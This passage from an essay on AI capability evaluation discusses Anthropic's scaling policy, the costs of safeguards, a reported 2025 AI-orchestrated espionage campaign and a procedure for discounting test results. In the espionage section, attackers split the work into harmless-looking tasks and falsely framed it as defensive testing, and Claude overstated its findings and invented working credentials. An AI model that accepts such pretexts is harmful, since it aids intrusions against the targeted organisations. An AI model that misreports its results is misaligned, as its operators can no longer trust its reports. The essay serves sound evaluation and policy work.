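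Ruling capabilities out became harder as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

Later that month, the company rewrote the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on developers, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these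 recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Karnofsky had anticipated this problem in 2024 and suggested that early commitments could contain an escape clause.

The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a check on slipping standards. It argues that models have already met or nearly met the conditions people would have written in 2020, and concludes that companies should pause. This is a weak argument for a pause, because anyone who writes the conditions now can choose ones that models have already met. It is still worth asking whether an ability that would have alarmed evaluators a few years ago has become less dangerous or just more familiar.

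### What false alarms cost

Acting on every capability that nobody can rule out would burden users and developers. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifier models that screen conversations and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons, and it called false positives "inevitable". A vaccine researcher may lose an afternoon because the classifiers block a legitimate question. The classifiers also need extra computing power, and the company has to vet organisations that want exemptions.

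These costs are small compared with those of halting development, so the two measures should need different amounts of evidence. Let p be the probability that a safeguard is necessary, C its cost if it turns out to be unnecessary, and L the net loss from not having it when it is needed. Using the safeguard is better when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If L is 99 times C, as it might be for a narrow filter against biological weapons, the developer should act when p exceeds 1%. If L is only four times C, as it might be for a long halt, the developer should act when p exceeds 20%. In the hospital example, counting one discount three times lowered the estimate from 40% to 18%. With that error, the developer would still apply the filter but would wrongly decide against the halt.

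C should also account for how long a safeguard stays in place. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but by July 2026 it had committed in its policy to maintaining or strengthening them. Later models may well have needed them. Even so, a developer that adopts a precaution should expect to keep it for years, and should set a date for reviewing whether it is still needed.

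### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

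Critics pointed out that the attackers had relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that they had invented nothing new. But the novelty of the tools is a poor measure of danger, because the victims lost the same data either way and other groups can download the same tools. The objection would matter if the group could have done as much, as quickly, with those tools and no model. Neither Anthropic nor its critics had a comparison that could settle this.

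The model's errors do affect how dangerous it is. Anthropic reported that Claude had overstated its findings, claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret. Somebody had to check its claims, which used up some of the time the model had saved. If the model reduces the human work in an operation by 80% to 90%, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. If checking takes up another 10% of the original work, they could run only about three to five times as many, which is still a large gain. Anthropic's percentages describe how much of the work AI did, so the true gain would be smaller if people kept the slowest parts. It would also be wrong to subtract the errors from the number of successful intrusions, because those intrusions succeeded despite the errors.

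The human role limits who could repeat the campaign. A state-sponsored group has skilled operators who can choose targets and recognise a false claim, so its success is weak evidence about what a novice could do but direct evidence about what similar groups could do. For those groups, even a few intrusions among 30 targets may be valuable.

The most serious criticism was that Anthropic had published too few technical details for outsiders to check its account. This criticism concerns whether the events happened as described, so it could justify discounting the account whatever kind of attacker was involved. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing both that its model was powerful and that its staff could catch misuse. These are good reasons to be less confident in the 80% to 90% figure, and they would apply even if the attackers had written every tool themselves.

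### A procedure for handling discounts

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a test score is an inference about capability and depends on assumptions that evaluators usually leave unstated. They tested seven open-weight models under several statistical theories of capability. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but under a theory that accounts for question difficulty, its estimated ability was lower on the task with easier questions. Another theory includes a "guess probability", the chance that a model without the necessary skills answers correctly through luck or a shortcut. A reviewer who dismisses a success as memorisation makes a claim about that probability, usually without estimating it.

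They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators explain what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, and which conditions they varied or held fixed. Evaluators also check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories. For the hospital servers, evaluators could assess the results once counting adapted exploits in full and once excluding them, then report whether the verdict changed.

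*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, with review by outside experts. Two such assumptions are that evaluators have considered every relevant threat and that they have brought out the model's full ability. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions. If they are right, their rule could halt most work on advanced models. A milder rule, under which an unjustified discount would not count, would suit discounts, since they are also assumptions that make a model look safer.

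These proposals can be combined into a procedure that follows a result from the test to the decision.

1. Before the test, evaluators list the mechanisms that would count against a result and explain why the attacker would lack them. Answers left exposed in the test environment belong on this list, while public tools do not.
2. The red team records the outcome and the mechanism separately. The outcome record covers the attacker, the target, the attempts, the successes, the cost and any human help. The team removes successes that depended on a listed mechanism, and notes each removal.
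3. Some judges see only the outcome record and others see both. Each judge writes down a probability that the model has reached the threshold before discussing it with anyone.
4. Anyone who proposes a further discount states it as a prediction, and evaluators test it.
5. The person who decides receives the original estimate, the size of each accepted discount and the final estimate, so that nobody applies the same discount twice.
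6. The developer publishes the judges' disagreements and their reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Judges who see only outcomes cannot be biased by knowing the mechanism, but they also cannot notice a flaw that nobody listed. If they disagree with the judges who know the mechanism, the evaluators should find out whether the better-informed judges spotted a real flaw or were merely unimpressed by the method. Some flaws will be unexpected, so people must be able to propose discounts after seeing the results. The report should mark these discounts as late additions, because people can easily find objections to a result they already dislike.

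A developer may have to decide on a safeguard before evaluators have tested every discount. If the safeguard is easy to adopt, the developer can ignore untested discounts and adopt it. For a more burdensome safeguard, such as a long halt, it may have to give an untested discount some weight, and should then set a deadline for evaluators to test it.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, already provides for some published dissent. External reviewers write a public report on where they disagree with the company's risk analysis, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential. But the policy guarantees such a review only when the company's risk report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. In other cases, Anthropic says it will work towards one.

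The fourth step would change how people write reports. A dismissive sentence might read, "The model succeeded only by retrieving known exploits and running standard tools, so the result does not indicate a significant offensive capability." Nobody could show this to be false, because it doesn't specify what a significant capability would have achieved. A testable version might read:

We predict that the model will raise the success rate of people with basic computing training by less than 20 percentage points. Two groups will each make 200 attempts on unfamiliar servers of the kind small hospitals use. Both groups will have the same time, web access and public tools, but only one will have the model. If the 95% confidence interval for the gain includes 20 points or more, we will withdraw this discount.

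If the groups succeed 40% and 30% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the interval runs from about 1 to 19 points and the reviewer can keep the discount. With success rates of 45% and 30%, the interval runs from about 6 to 24 points, and the reviewer has to withdraw the discount even though every exploit was public.
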